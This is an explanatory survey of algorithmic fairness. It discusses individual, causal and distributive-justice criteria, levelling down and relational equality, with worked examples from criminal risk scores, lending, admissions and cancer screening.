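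They tried the method on 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data, including their race, sex, age and criminal record but not whether they reoffended, and marked the pairs they thought deserved equal treatment. The students received no guidance on what fairness meant. They marked 1,432 pairs, or about 33 each. For some students, the model could become much fairer by their own standard with only a slight loss of accuracy. For others, every step towards their standard reduced accuracy about as much as replacing the model's predictions with random ones would. The number of pairs a student marked explained only part of this difference. Among students who marked about 16 pairs, the model's error rate still varied by nearly eight percentage points.

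The study therefore found 43 separate standards of similarity. Its participants were undergraduates at a research university, not the people whom COMPAS scores. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this limit and offer the study as a template for work with people such as inmates. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang and colleagues, 2019) also collected human judgements, but about the risk of reoffending. Asking about risk presupposes that similar people are those with similar risk, which is one of the points in dispute.

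Two papers from 2026 continue this work. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn the measure from answers to questions like "is person i more similar to j or to k?". They assume that a true measure exists and that experts give wrong answers more often when j and k are almost equally similar to i. Under those and some technical assumptions, they prove that their estimate approaches the true measure as the number of people grows. Assuming a true measure suits their main example, diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, because two X-rays really do show more or less similar evidence of disease. It is less clear what the true measure would be for Rosa and Tim, and if the experts all prefer raw scores, the method will learn to use raw scores too.

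Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, separates two questions that d combines: which people are similar, and how far apart their scores may be. For the first question, ten annotators judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and ten judged 500 pairs of white defendants, with race omitted from the profiles. Their agreement was 0.55 for the Black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. For the second, 30 Black and 30 white respondents judged whether the gap in risk scores was acceptable for pairs that counted as similar. The typical Black respondent accepted gaps of up to about 0.04 and the typical white respondent up to about 0.06, but the samples were too small to establish that the two groups differ.

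Shah's results also show that a model can be made to meet a standard for scores without changing any decisions. He moved all of a trained model's scores nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5. Violations of the respondents' standard fell from 22% of the tested pairs to none, yet every decision at a cutoff of 0.5 stayed the same. Dwork and colleagues' condition prevents this if D compares the final decisions, because two similar people on opposite sides of the cutoff would still be certain to get opposite results.

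Disagreement about the similarity measure can also require larger changes to people's scores. In one of Shah's examples, five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. One standard treats the first and second person as similar, and also the third and fourth. Another pairs the second with the third and the fourth with the fifth. Each allows a gap of up to 0.05 within a pair. An institution that knows which standard applies never has to move a score by more than 0.1. One that must satisfy both has to move some scores by 0.4, because the pairs form a chain that links the lowest scorer to the highest.

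### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Many researchers present individual and group fairness as rivals. Suppose an employer adjusts its hiring model so that it selects women as often as men. A man who loses an interview this way can point to women who got one with very similar qualifications. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness don't rest on conflicting principles. What conflicts is people's assumptions about why the groups differ, and each assumption has an individual and a group version:

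| Assumed reason for the difference between groups | Individual fairness | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Raw similarity measure | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Similarity measure adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

Binns gives the example of a bank whose records show that women repay less reliably than men. The bank finds that its clerks gave men more leeway with late payments, and that women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it considers these causes unjust, it can equalise approval rates, or it can correct women's records before comparing individuals. Either way, some men will complain that they lost a loan to a less qualified woman. If the bank thinks the difference reflects choices people are responsible for, it can use raw records or equal calibration, and that complaint will rarely arise.

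Binns argues that individual fairness, like group fairness, does not treat people as individuals. A model gives the same result to everyone with the same features, based on what happened to earlier people with those features. This is still generalising from a group, though a smaller one. Anyone who objects to all such generalising has reason to reject predictive models altogether.

A theorem by Dwork and colleagues expresses Binns's argument mathematically. The earthmover distance between two groups is the smallest average distance, according to d, that members of one group would have to move to match the other. They proved that this distance equals the largest gap in admission rates that individual fairness permits. Suppose one group's scores are the other's shifted down by 100 points, and all scores lie within 400 points of each other. Under the raw measure from the example above, the earthmover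 distance is 0.25, so a college can be individually fair while its admission rates differ by 25 percentage points. Under the adjusted measure, the distance is 0, so individual fairness guarantees statistical parity.

The theorem also shows that a conflict remains if a college keeps the raw measure and the groups are far apart on it. Requiring parity as well then leaves the college little choice but to give nearly everyone the same chance. Binns would say that such a college has not decided why the groups differ. This seems right when parity is meant to correct for past injustice. But a medical school might accept raw scores as accurate and still want equal admission rates for another reason, such as training doctors for communities that lack them, and then its two aims would really conflict.

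### Decisions that group does not cause

The causal ideals make use of a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the first influences the second. A simple diagram for a lender might contain these pathways:

- Sex → decision, if the lender uses sex directly.
- Sex → pay → income → decision, if employers pay women less for the same work.
- Sex → occupation → income → decision, if women more often enter lower-paid occupations.
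- Age → income → decision, which doesn't start from sex.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it is the same in the actual world and in a counterfactual world where that person belonged to a different group. They demonstrated the idea on predictions of success in law school. In symbols, for someone with features x in group a, and for every other group a′,

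P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

U is everything about the person that their group does not influence. "A←a′" means setting the person's group to a′ and recalculating every factor the group influences. The part after the bar is the same on both sides, so both sides describe the same person.

Suppose that being a woman lowers an applicant's income by $10,000 a year, with $4,000 of that coming from unequal pay and $6,000 from occupation. A lender that approves everyone who earns at least $50,000 refuses a woman who earns $45,000. If she had been a man, she would have earned $55,000 and received the loan, so the refusal is counterfactually unfair. The lender can fix this by deciding on age alone, which sex doesn't influence in the diagram, or by adding $10,000 to every woman's income before applying the cutoff. The second remedy has the same form as adding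 100 points to Rosa's score. A causal model is therefore one way to obtain a similarity measure, and it has the advantage that the size of the adjustment is estimated rather than guessed.

Counterfactual fairness blocks every pathway that starts from group, which many people find too strict. A lender may think it fair to consider income regardless of how people came by it. Path-specific criteria block only the pathways that someone has judged illegitimate. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) let the user name "resolving variables", which are factors that group influences in a way the user accepts. A decision is then discriminatory only if some pathway runs from group to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. In their example, women may be admitted to college at a lower rate because they apply to more competitive departments,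 and the choice of department might count as a resolving variable. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2018) estimate the size of group's effect along the forbidden pathways and require the model to keep it within a set limit.

Whether it is fair to refuse the woman who earns $45,000 depends on this judgement. If unequal pay is illegitimate but occupation is legitimate, the lender should add back only $4,000, so she counts as earning $49,000 and the refusal is fair. If occupation is illegitimate too, perhaps because schools steered her away from better-paid work, the refusal is unfair. Better data could show how strongly schools steer girls towards certain occupations, but not whether a lender is responsible for making up for it.

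Researchers also dispute how much the causal criterion adds to statistical parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that every model that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies statistical parity, and that any model that satisfies statistical parity can be trivially changed to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Their two simple methods were fairer, more accurate and more efficient than three existing counterfactual fairness algorithms on several data sets. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the equivalence.

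A lender can satisfy counterfactual fairness and still approve different groups at different rates. Suppose that people often move to the countryside when they retire, so that age influences where they live but not the reverse. A lender that decides on age alone would treat each applicant the same wherever they lived, which satisfies counterfactual fairness between city and rural residents. Yet its approval rates for the two groups would differ. This can happen whenever a decision depends on a feature that is associated with group membership but not influenced by it.

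### Whether race and sex are separable causes

All the causal criteria assume that a model can change a person's group and keep the rest of the person fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that this makes sense for sex. Their example is an algorithm that predicts who will become a good programmer. It has no data on sex, but it learns that people who studied mathematics do well. In the usual causal diagram, sex influences the choice of subject, which influences the prediction. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that being a man, as a social category, partly consists in being the kind of person others steer towards mathematics. On this view, the arrow from sex to mathematics does not link a cause to a separate effect, and nobody can remove the influence of sex and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. Similar arguments apply to race, if being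 Black in the United States partly consists in facing subordination and heavy policing.

Even someone who keeps the usual diagram faces a related difficulty. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, point out that users of counterfactual fairness must decide which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. "Had this applicant been white" could mean that her skin had been lighter at the interview, or that she had been born to white parents and grown up in a different neighbourhood. The same decision can pass the fairness test under one reading and fail it under the other.

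In a reply reported by the encyclopedia, Weinberger keeps the causal approach but applies it to the signals of race and sex. An employer responds to signals such as a name or a photograph, not to race as a whole, and researchers can change those signals. In audit studies, for instance, they send employers identical applications under different names. This answers the objection well for the direct pathway from group to decision. It does less for the longer pathways through schooling and income, where no single signal stands for a lifetime of different treatment. Those longer pathways distinguish counterfactual fairness from merely ignoring group.

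Some recent tests don't use counterfactual people. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) takes equal treatment to mean that a model's internal logic doesn't depend on group, directly or indirectly. The test first calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's score. A second model then predicts people's group from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. The test can detect unfairness that statistical parity misses, such as when a model favours women through one feature and penalises them equally through another. But it is as strict as full counterfactual fairness in one respect. A lender's model that relies on income will fail if men's and women's incomes differ enough to reveal their sex, even if the lender has a good reason to consider income. Ferrara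 describes another method, CONDOR, that checks only whether a ranking still depends on group among people with the same relevant features. The auditor then has to decide which features are relevant, much as users of path-specific criteria have to decide which pathways are legitimate.

### Whether causal criteria make everyone worse off

The other main objection is that satisfying causal criteria can lead to worse results. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan and colleagues (2022) considered a college that values both the academic preparedness and the diversity of its students. They proved that for almost every possible population of applicants, a policy that satisfies one of the prominent causal criteria is worse than some available alternative. Everyone who values both goals would prefer that alternative, however they weigh the two.

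However many places the college gives each group, it gets the best-prepared class by admitting the top applicants from each, which means setting one cutoff per group. Causal criteria almost always rule out such cutoffs, so the college has to reject some applicants in favour of less prepared ones from the same group. This lowers preparedness without increasing diversity.

Under one prominent criterion, Nilforoshan and colleagues found that the college has to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. An averaging argument shows how this can happen. The lending example assumed that being a man would have raised the woman's income by exactly $10,000. In reality, the increase might have been larger or smaller, so there are many men she might have been. Counterfactual fairness then requires her chance of approval to equal the average chance of those men. Suppose she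 has the highest chance of any applicant. The average can match hers only if every man she might have been has that same chance. By the same reasoning, so does every woman those men might have been. If group affects every feature the lender uses, and anyone might have had any profile, the argument extends to all applicants, and the lender must approve everyone with the same probability.

One reply is that the proof judges policies only by their results. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to cause a refusal may accept worse results to avoid that wrong, just as courts exclude some reliable evidence because of how the police obtained it. This position is coherent, but it is harder to defend when the alternative would admit more people from the disadvantaged group and those it admits are better prepared, because the criterion then harms some of the people it is meant to protect. A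 more modest reply, which the proof doesn't count against, is to use causal criteria to detect discrimination and not as constraints that a policy must satisfy exactly.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) argue in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that a model's accuracy should be judged against a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which group has no effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly. In that world the base rates are equal, so statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity no longer conflict, and making a model fairer also makes it more accurate. Nobody can observe this world, so they approximate it by adjusting the data before training. In simulations and on US mortgage data, models trained on the adjusted data satisfied several criteria at once without losing accuracy when judged against this approximation.

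Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that this definition of the fair world is justified only if actual differences in base rates come entirely from past discrimination and biased data. However, they also allow a version in which some pathways are legitimate. Even a lender that agrees with them about the cause collects repayments in the actual world, where the gain in accuracy may not appear.

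## Ideals taken from theories of distributive justice

Most of the criteria described so far compare people or groups with each other. They don't measure how well off a decision system leaves anyone, so a lender can reach statistical parity by approving all applicants or refusing them all. Political philosophers study the broader question of who should get what, which they call distributive justice. Researchers have used theories of distributive justice to explain what existing criteria assume, to choose between criteria and to design new ones.

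### Equality of opportunity

Equality of opportunity is the ideal that people should compete for desirable positions on fair terms, and that unequal results are acceptable if they do. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, link several versions of it to machine learning, including these three:

- Formal equality of opportunity requires that positions are open to everyone and that selectors consider only relevant qualifications. Heidari and colleagues equate it with removing group membership from the data. An employer can satisfy it even if prejudice has kept many women from getting the degree that the job requires.
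- Rawlsian equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their sex, race or social background.
- Luck-egalitarian equality of opportunity also corrects for the ways in which people's circumstances affect how much effort they make.

Economists make these ideas precise by dividing the influences on a person's results into circumstances (c), for which the person is not responsible, and "effort" (e), which covers everything that may justify inequality. On Rawls's view this includes talent. Let F(u | c, e) be the distribution of a benefit u among people with circumstances c and effort e. The Rawlsian version requires, for every level of effort and any two circumstances c and c′,

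F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e)

The luck-egalitarian version, which comes from the economist John Roemer, replaces e with a person's rank in effort among people who share their circumstances. Suppose years of education count as effort and sex as a circumstance. Among job applicants, Alice has 5 years of education and Anna has 3, while Ben has 7 and Bob has 5. The Rawlsian version gives Alice the same prospects as Bob, because both have 5 years. The luck-egalitarian version gives her the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first among applicants of their own sex, and it may place Bob below her.

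Heidari and colleagues showed that several fairness criteria are special cases of these definitions. They take the benefit u to be what a person receives minus what the person should receive given their effort. Suppose a loan is worth 1 and only people who would repay it should get one. For someone who would repay, u is 0 if the lender approves the loan and −1 if it refuses. For someone who would default, u is 1 if the lender approves and 0 if it refuses. The Rawlsian version then requires that people with the same outcome, repayment or default, have the same chance of approval in every group, which is equalized odds. If everyone counts as equally deserving, the same definition yields statistical parity.

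Predictive parity is a luck-egalitarian case, in which the lender's decision represents what a person deserves and repayment represents what they receive. This reading is strained for lending, because repayment isn't a benefit that the lender gives to anyone.

The derivation of equalized odds depends on the moral assumption that borrowers with the same repayment outcome are equally deserving. If rural borrowers default more often because lenders charged them more interest, their defaults partly reflect circumstances, and equalized odds no longer amounts to Rawlsian equality of opportunity. Heidari and colleagues leave it to experts and the people concerned to decide which features count as effort, and note that Roemer would have each society decide democratically. They also found in an experiment that using a metric whose assumptions don't hold can greatly reduce the disadvantaged group's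 welfare.

### Rules for dividing benefits between groups

Other theories of distributive justice rank whole distributions. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, state four of them as rules about the average benefit of each group, and utilitarianism can take the same form. For two groups of equal size with average benefits x and y, the rules are:

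| Theory | Rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | Make the groups' benefits as equal as possible | Minimise the gap between x and y |
| Utilitarianism | Make the total benefit as large as possible | Maximise x + y |
| Maximin | Make the worst-off group as well off as possible | Maximise the smaller of x and y |
| Prioritarianism | Increase the total, but give more weight to gains for worse-off groups | For example, minimise 1/x + 1/y |
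| Sufficientarianism | Bring every group up to a set level t | Require x ≥ t and y ≥ t |

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended sufficientarianism with a case in which ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive and only forty units exist. If the medicine were divided equally, each person would get four units and everyone would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people would save them.

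Suppose that a hospital must choose between three models that screen patients for lung cancer. The two patient groups include equal numbers of people with cancer, and the models raise equally many false alarms. The benefit is the detection rate, meaning the percentage of people with cancer whom the model flags. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Model K | Model L | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, group A | 92 | 70 | 84 |
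| Detection rate, group B | 70 | 70 | 76 |
| Gap | 22 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 162 | 140 | 160 |
| Lower rate | 70 | 70 | 76 |
| Both rates at least 75 | No | No | Yes |
| Sum of 1/x and 1/y | 0.02516 | 0.02857 | 0.02506 |

Strict equality favours L, which finds the fewest cancers. Utilitarianism favours K. Maximin, a threshold of 75 and the prioritarian formula all favour M, but the last two depend on numbers that someone has to choose. All three models would pass a threshold of 70, and none would pass one of 80. The prioritarian formula favours M only narrowly, and a milder one, such as the product of the two rates, would favour K by 6,440 to 6,384.

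In *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, Rigobon (2023) treats this choice as a matter of degree, set by a parameter λ. His formula averages e^(λ × loss) over the population, takes the logarithm and divides by λ. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches the average loss, which a utilitarian would minimise. As λ grows, the result approaches the largest loss, which a supporter of maximin would minimise. If the loss is the share of cancers that a model misses in each group, K does better than M when λ is below about 1.9, and M does better when it is higher.

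Rigobon mainly applies the formula to individuals. He points out that maximin between groups is still utilitarian within each group because it compares only group averages, and a group with a good average may include people for whom the model works very badly. On several real data sets, he also found that more complex models could improve both the total and the worst results, so a hospital that can build a better model may not have to choose between K and M.

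Detection rates are a convenient measure of benefit because finding a cancer nearly always helps the patient, but a loan helps a borrower who repays it and harms one who can't. In an illustration, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues assign a value of +10 to a loan that the borrower repays and −5 to one that ends in default. Refusing an applicant counts as −1 if they would have repaid and 0 if they would have defaulted. The lender described earlier has equal error rates in both groups, approving 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not. With these values, however, city applicants gain 3.4 on average and rural applicants only 0.76, because a smaller share of rural applicants can repay.

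Whether this inequality matters depends on who has a claim to benefit. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues call the feature that settles this a "claim differentiator". In their lending example, only people who would repay have a claim. Their average benefit is 7.8 in both the city and the countryside, so by this standard the lender treats the groups equally. But the standard ignores the harm that bad loans do to defaulters. A lender that approved everyone would score 10, the best possible, for both groups. When the researchers tested this kind of fairness on German credit data, most of the best available compromises between it and profit would have lost the bank money.

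Rules about group averages can also produce odd treatment within a group. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved that under any of these theories, the best compromises between a decision-maker's goals and fairness set a separate cutoff for each group. Depending on how the designer measures benefits, a cutoff may be an upper limit, so a lender approves the people in a group who are less likely to repay and refuses those who are more likely to repay.

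### Levelling down

Moving from model K to model L would lower detection in group A from 92% to 70% without helping anyone in group B. Philosophers call this levelling down. It is a standard objection to strict equality, since it is hard to see how a change that benefits nobody could be an improvement. Most egalitarians value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that L is better than K in one respect but worse overall.

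Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that algorithmic fairness has nevertheless adopted "strict egalitarianism by default". They attribute this more to how researchers measure fairness than to what researchers believe. Researchers usually report only the gap between groups, which is 22 points for K, 8 for M and 0 for L. These figures don't show that L misses the most cancers.

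Parity criteria can be met partly by making the better-served group worse off, because they don't fix the level at which groups should be equal. Equal cancer detection rates satisfy such a criterion whether they are 0%, 70% or 100%. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion, and changing a prediction reduces accuracy least for borderline patients, whose estimated risk is close to the cutoff. Both groups have such patients, so the most accurate way to reach parity is to reclassify some in the worse-served group as high-risk and some in the better-served group as low-risk. Some of the patients reclassified as low-risk will have cancer that doctors would otherwise have found.

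Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example with three criteria: equal rates of positive decisions, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates. Each time, the rate rose for the worse-off group and fell for the better-off group. A method from AI Fairness 360 had the same effect. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who analyzed image-recognition systems and found that most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

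Zietlow and colleagues plainly found levelling down. The toolkit results are harder to interpret because one group gained, as group B would if the hospital moved from K to M. Mittelstadt and colleagues count a loss as levelling down only if the other group's gain didn't require it. By this definition, moving to M is levelling down if the hospital could have had a model with rates of 92% and 76%, but not otherwise.

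Mittelstadt and colleagues checked in one of their data sets whether women could gain as much without men losing. The standard method had raised women's rate of positive decisions and lowered men's until the two met. They raised women's rate to the same level and left men's rate alone, which also preserved more accuracy. Lowering men's rate had therefore only closed the rest of the gap. This is good evidence, but it concerns a single data set in which positive decisions were unlimited. A hospital that can offer only 1,000 follow-up scans can't refer more people from one group without referring fewer from the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that taking away an advantage can be justified when a good is scarce.

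Their remedy is a "minimum rate constraint", which requires every group to have at least a set rate, rather than equal rates. Lowering the better-off group's rate therefore never helps a developer satisfy the constraint. This is the same kind of rule as the threshold of 75 and has the same weakness. With a minimum of 70, the hospital could keep K and its gap of 22 points. Mittelstadt and colleagues say the people involved in each case should discuss what level is acceptable.

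Kuppler and colleagues endorse strict equality of prediction errors because they see no obvious reason why some individuals should deserve or need more errors than others. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite this defence of parity and reply that it ignores the harm to patients whose cancers go undetected. If nobody deserves more errors, group B does have a complaint about model K, but it doesn't follow that the hospital should respond by missing more cancers in group A.

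Another defence is that levelling down can put pressure on institutions, as in Hardt, Price and Srebro's argument that equalized odds pushes lenders to collect better data. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly allow that a developer could deliberately make a model worse for the majority so that a company can't deploy it until it works for everyone. They compare this with Benton County, Oregon, which suspended all marriage licences during a dispute over same-sex marriage. Gay and lesbian residents understood the suspension as a temporary step towards extending marriage to them. By contrast, when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. This argument is stronger for lending than for screening, where giving the hospital an incentive to improve would mean missed diagnoses for patients.

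The word "strict" also exaggerates what many developers do, since they often tolerate a small gap. If the hospital allows a gap of up to 10 points, it will choose M over L because M finds more cancers. But the problem remains if a model with rates of 92% and 76% is available. The hospital would have to reject that model because its gap is 16 points, and would choose M even though M is worse for group A and no better for group B.

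### Choosing a metric with Rawls's principles

Buijsman (2023) argues in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* that developers need a theory of justice to choose between fairness metrics, because technical methods can only set out the options. He discusses a decision tree by Ruf and Detyniecki in which users answer a series of questions to select a metric. A bank that wants to help an underprivileged group would naturally give answers that lead to statistical parity. But Liu and colleagues found in simulations that statistical parity can leave such a group worse off in the long run, because more of its members receive loans they can't repay. Loi and Christen proposed scoring each algorithm on six moral principles and weighting the scores by the probability that each principle is true. Buijsman objects that they offer no principled way to set the scores or the weights, and that choosing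 between abstract moral principles may be harder than choosing between two kinds of error.

He turns instead to Rawls, whose two principles of justice contain three requirements. In order of priority, they are:

1. Everyone has the same basic liberties.
2. Positions that carry unequal rewards are open to all under fair equality of opportunity.
3. Social and economic inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. This is the difference principle, the best-known form of maximin.

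Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) summarise the method in *Measuring the right thing*. Basic liberties are rarely at stake in decisions such as hiring or pricing insurance. In hiring, fair equality of opportunity takes priority. They interpret it causally, to mean that an applicant's social background should have no effect on their chances, so it requires a causal metric. In lending, the difference principle applies. The developer identifies the worst-off group, works out which kind of decision affects its members most, and chooses the metric that tracks those decisions. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, loans that borrowers can't repay did by far the most damage, so the bank should compare false positive rates. In medical diagnosis, false negatives may be the most harmful error.

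Unlike a decision tree, the method gives a reason for each choice. Its weak point is the step from identifying the most harmful error to requiring equal rates of that error across groups. The difference principle requires the worst-off group to do as well as possible, rather than as well as other groups. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge this, but they think that equal false positive rates will very probably also be best for the worst-off group in lending, and that if they aren't, the bank can maximise that group's financial position directly.

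In the screening example, the hospital should not equalise the rates of the most harmful error, the false negative. These rates are 8% and 30% for K, 30% and 30% for L, and 16% and 24% for M. A hospital that equalised them would choose L, but M is the best option under the difference principle. The hospital can use Rawls's theory to decide which error to measure, but it should then make the higher of the two rates as low as possible.

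A more basic objection is that Rawls didn't intend his principles for single decisions. Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, points out that they govern the "basic structure of society", the way major institutions distribute rights, duties and the benefits of cooperation. Predicting who will reoffend is a much narrower problem. Michelson considers it an open question whether principles for the basic structure can justify a fairness metric at all.

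Buijsman and Veluwenkamp reply that Rawls's ideas apply more widely than the setting he developed them for. They also concede that Buijsman defends his choice of Rawls only by noting Rawls's influence. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues treat a decision algorithm as analogous to a social institution. That analogy is reasonable for a credit score that nearly every lender uses, because the score helps determine who can buy a home or start a business.

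The case for Rawls's difference principle is weaker for one bank's mortgage model. The least advantaged members of society may never apply for a mortgage, so helping the worst-off applicants is not the same as satisfying the principle. Rawls's main argument for it is also harder to apply. He asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their place in society, their talents or their idea of a good life. Rigobon notes that people in a data set already know some of this, such as that they are seeking a high-interest loan or have been in prison. It is not obvious that they would choose the same rules. A bank can still adopt maximin, which favors the worst-off applicants, but it needs an argument that suits lending.

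### Whether group metrics describe an ideal distribution

Most theories of distributive justice concern what individuals should receive. No real system gives everyone exactly that, and the shortfalls may affect some groups more than others. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) argue that group metrics measure this unevenness. They think it is a misunderstanding to treat the metrics, as the discussion so far has, as measures of how far a system departs from a just distribution. An auditor therefore has to check both how close individuals are to the ideal and how the departures from it fall across groups.

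They show with examples that a system can pass either check and fail the other. In one example, every student deserves a B, but a biased teacher gives a C to everyone in a small minority. Overall, the grades are close to the ideal because nearly everyone gets a B, but all the errors affect one group. In another example, a bank clerk decides every loan application by tossing a coin. Neither group is at a disadvantage, but many people don't get what they deserve.

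The same distinction applies to other theories. Suppose justice requires everyone to have enough to live on. If 95% of people have enough and the other 5% all belong to one group, the society is close to the ideal but its failures are unfairly distributed. If only 1% of each group has enough, the failures are evenly distributed but nearly everyone lacks enough. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi illustrate the distinction for maximin with six workers who earn €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60 an hour. Maximin depends only on the lowest wage, which is €10 whoever earns it, so it can't distinguish a workplace where two groups alternate along the wage scale from one where a marginalised group has the three lowest wages.

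The argument also counts against applying the rules to group averages, as the screening example does. Suppose a person needs 100 units of food to survive. In one group, 95 people have 98 units and 5 have 200, so the average is 103.1. In another, 95 people have 102 units and 5 have 20, so the average is 97.9. Judged by averages, the first group has enough food and the second does not, even though 95 people starve in the first and only 5 in the second. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi propose comparing the share of each group that has enough. For maximin, they suggest comparing how the worst-off 5% of each group fare.

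The screening models provide a test of this account. The ideal is that doctors find every cancer, and the departures from it are the cancers they miss. Overall, K finds 81% of cancers, M finds 80% and L finds 70%. The gap in missed cancers is 22 points for K, 8 for M and 0 for L. L's misses are evenly distributed, but it is the furthest from the ideal. A developer who reports only the gap leaves out how far each model falls short of the ideal.

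The account doesn't determine whether K or M is better, because K is slightly closer to the ideal and M distributes its failures more evenly. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi say that how to balance closeness and evenness is a moral question. They mention the option of requiring equal departures from the ideal and then choosing the system closest to it, which would again lead the hospital to choose L. They recognise that requiring equal departures can lead to levelling down, and they interpret Mittelstadt and colleagues' minimum rates as another way to judge the departures. For example, a hospital could require that the system miss no more than 25% of the cancers in any group, which only M achieves.

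The account fits some uses of group metrics better than others. Equal error rates are easy to understand as a test of who bears a system's mistakes. But a medical school that wants equal admission rates in order to train doctors for every community could miss its target even if it judged every applicant correctly.

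## Ideals of equal standing and of ending structural injustice

In theories of distributive justice, the fairness of a decision system depends on what people get from it. Some philosophers think justice also depends on whether people relate to one another as equals, without domination or stigma, an ideal they call relational equality. A closely related ideal is to end structural injustice, the disadvantage that arises from the ordinary workings of laws, markets and customs, even when no single person is to blame. Under either ideal, a model can meet every parity criterion and still contribute to injustice.

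### Relational equality

Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, argues that most fairness research assumes distributive equality and therefore can't explain some of the harm that algorithms do. Kong's main example is Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook. It holds that unfair systems are wrong because they sustain discrimination, and that developers should therefore aim for equality of opportunity. Kong accepts the claim about discrimination but not the conclusion, and argues as follows:

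1. Unfair algorithms are wrong because they help sustain structural inequality, in which institutions and habits keep some groups below others over long periods.
2. One way they do this is through allocative harm, which means withholding opportunities or resources from a group. An advertising system that doesn't show housing ads to racial minorities is an example.
3. Another way is through representational harm, which means portraying or classifying a group in ways that reinforce its low status. For example, image-tagging software has labelled photographs of Black people "gorilla".
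4. Distributive equality explains why allocative harm is wrong, since people miss out on something for a morally irrelevant reason. It doesn't explain what is wrong with the "gorilla" label, because the complaint is not that Black people received too little of anything.
5. Relational equality does explain it, because the label presents Black people as inferior. Fairness therefore requires both kinds of equality.

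Kong takes the relational ideal from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who describes three kinds of objectionable hierarchy. In a hierarchy of esteem, public stereotypes stigmatise a group. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions give a group's interests less weight. In a hierarchy of domination, people live under the arbitrary power of others who don't have to answer to them.

Kong sorts representational harms into four forms, any one of which is enough to establish that a model does such harm:

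- Stereotyping, as when an image generator consistently draws chief executives as men.
- Demeaning. Kong's research team asked South Korean language models for stories about an unsolved murder involving a Pakistani and a Canadian, and the models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit.
- Erasing, as when people who search for "lesbian wedding" mostly get pictures of heterosexual weddings.
- Reifying, which means treating a social identity as a fixed natural fact. Airport body scanners that offer only "male" and "female" often raise an alarm for nonbinary travellers, whichever button the operator presses.

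One of Kong's cases of stereotyping comes from machine translation. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean he, she or they. If someone translates "She is a doctor" and "He is a nurse" into Turkish and back again, the software often returns "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". This mistranslation doesn't deny anyone a job or a loan. Someone who cares only about distribution could object to later effects, such as girls giving up on medicine, but would have no objection if those effects never occurred.

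Kong argues, following the philosopher Erin Beeghly, that a stereotype can do harm whether or not it is accurate, because it maintains the expectation that men hold the prestigious jobs. Kong makes this argument in reply to the defence that the software only reflects the fact that most doctors are men.

A distributive remedy would be to make the software write "he" for half of the doctors and "she" for the other half. Each choice would still be a guess, since the Turkish sentence doesn't specify a gender. Kong prefers a proposal by Chien and Danks called seamful design, in which software reveals choices that it would normally hide, for instance by showing several possible outputs. A translation tool built this way could offer both "he" and "she" and explain that the Turkish could mean either, which would also be more accurate.

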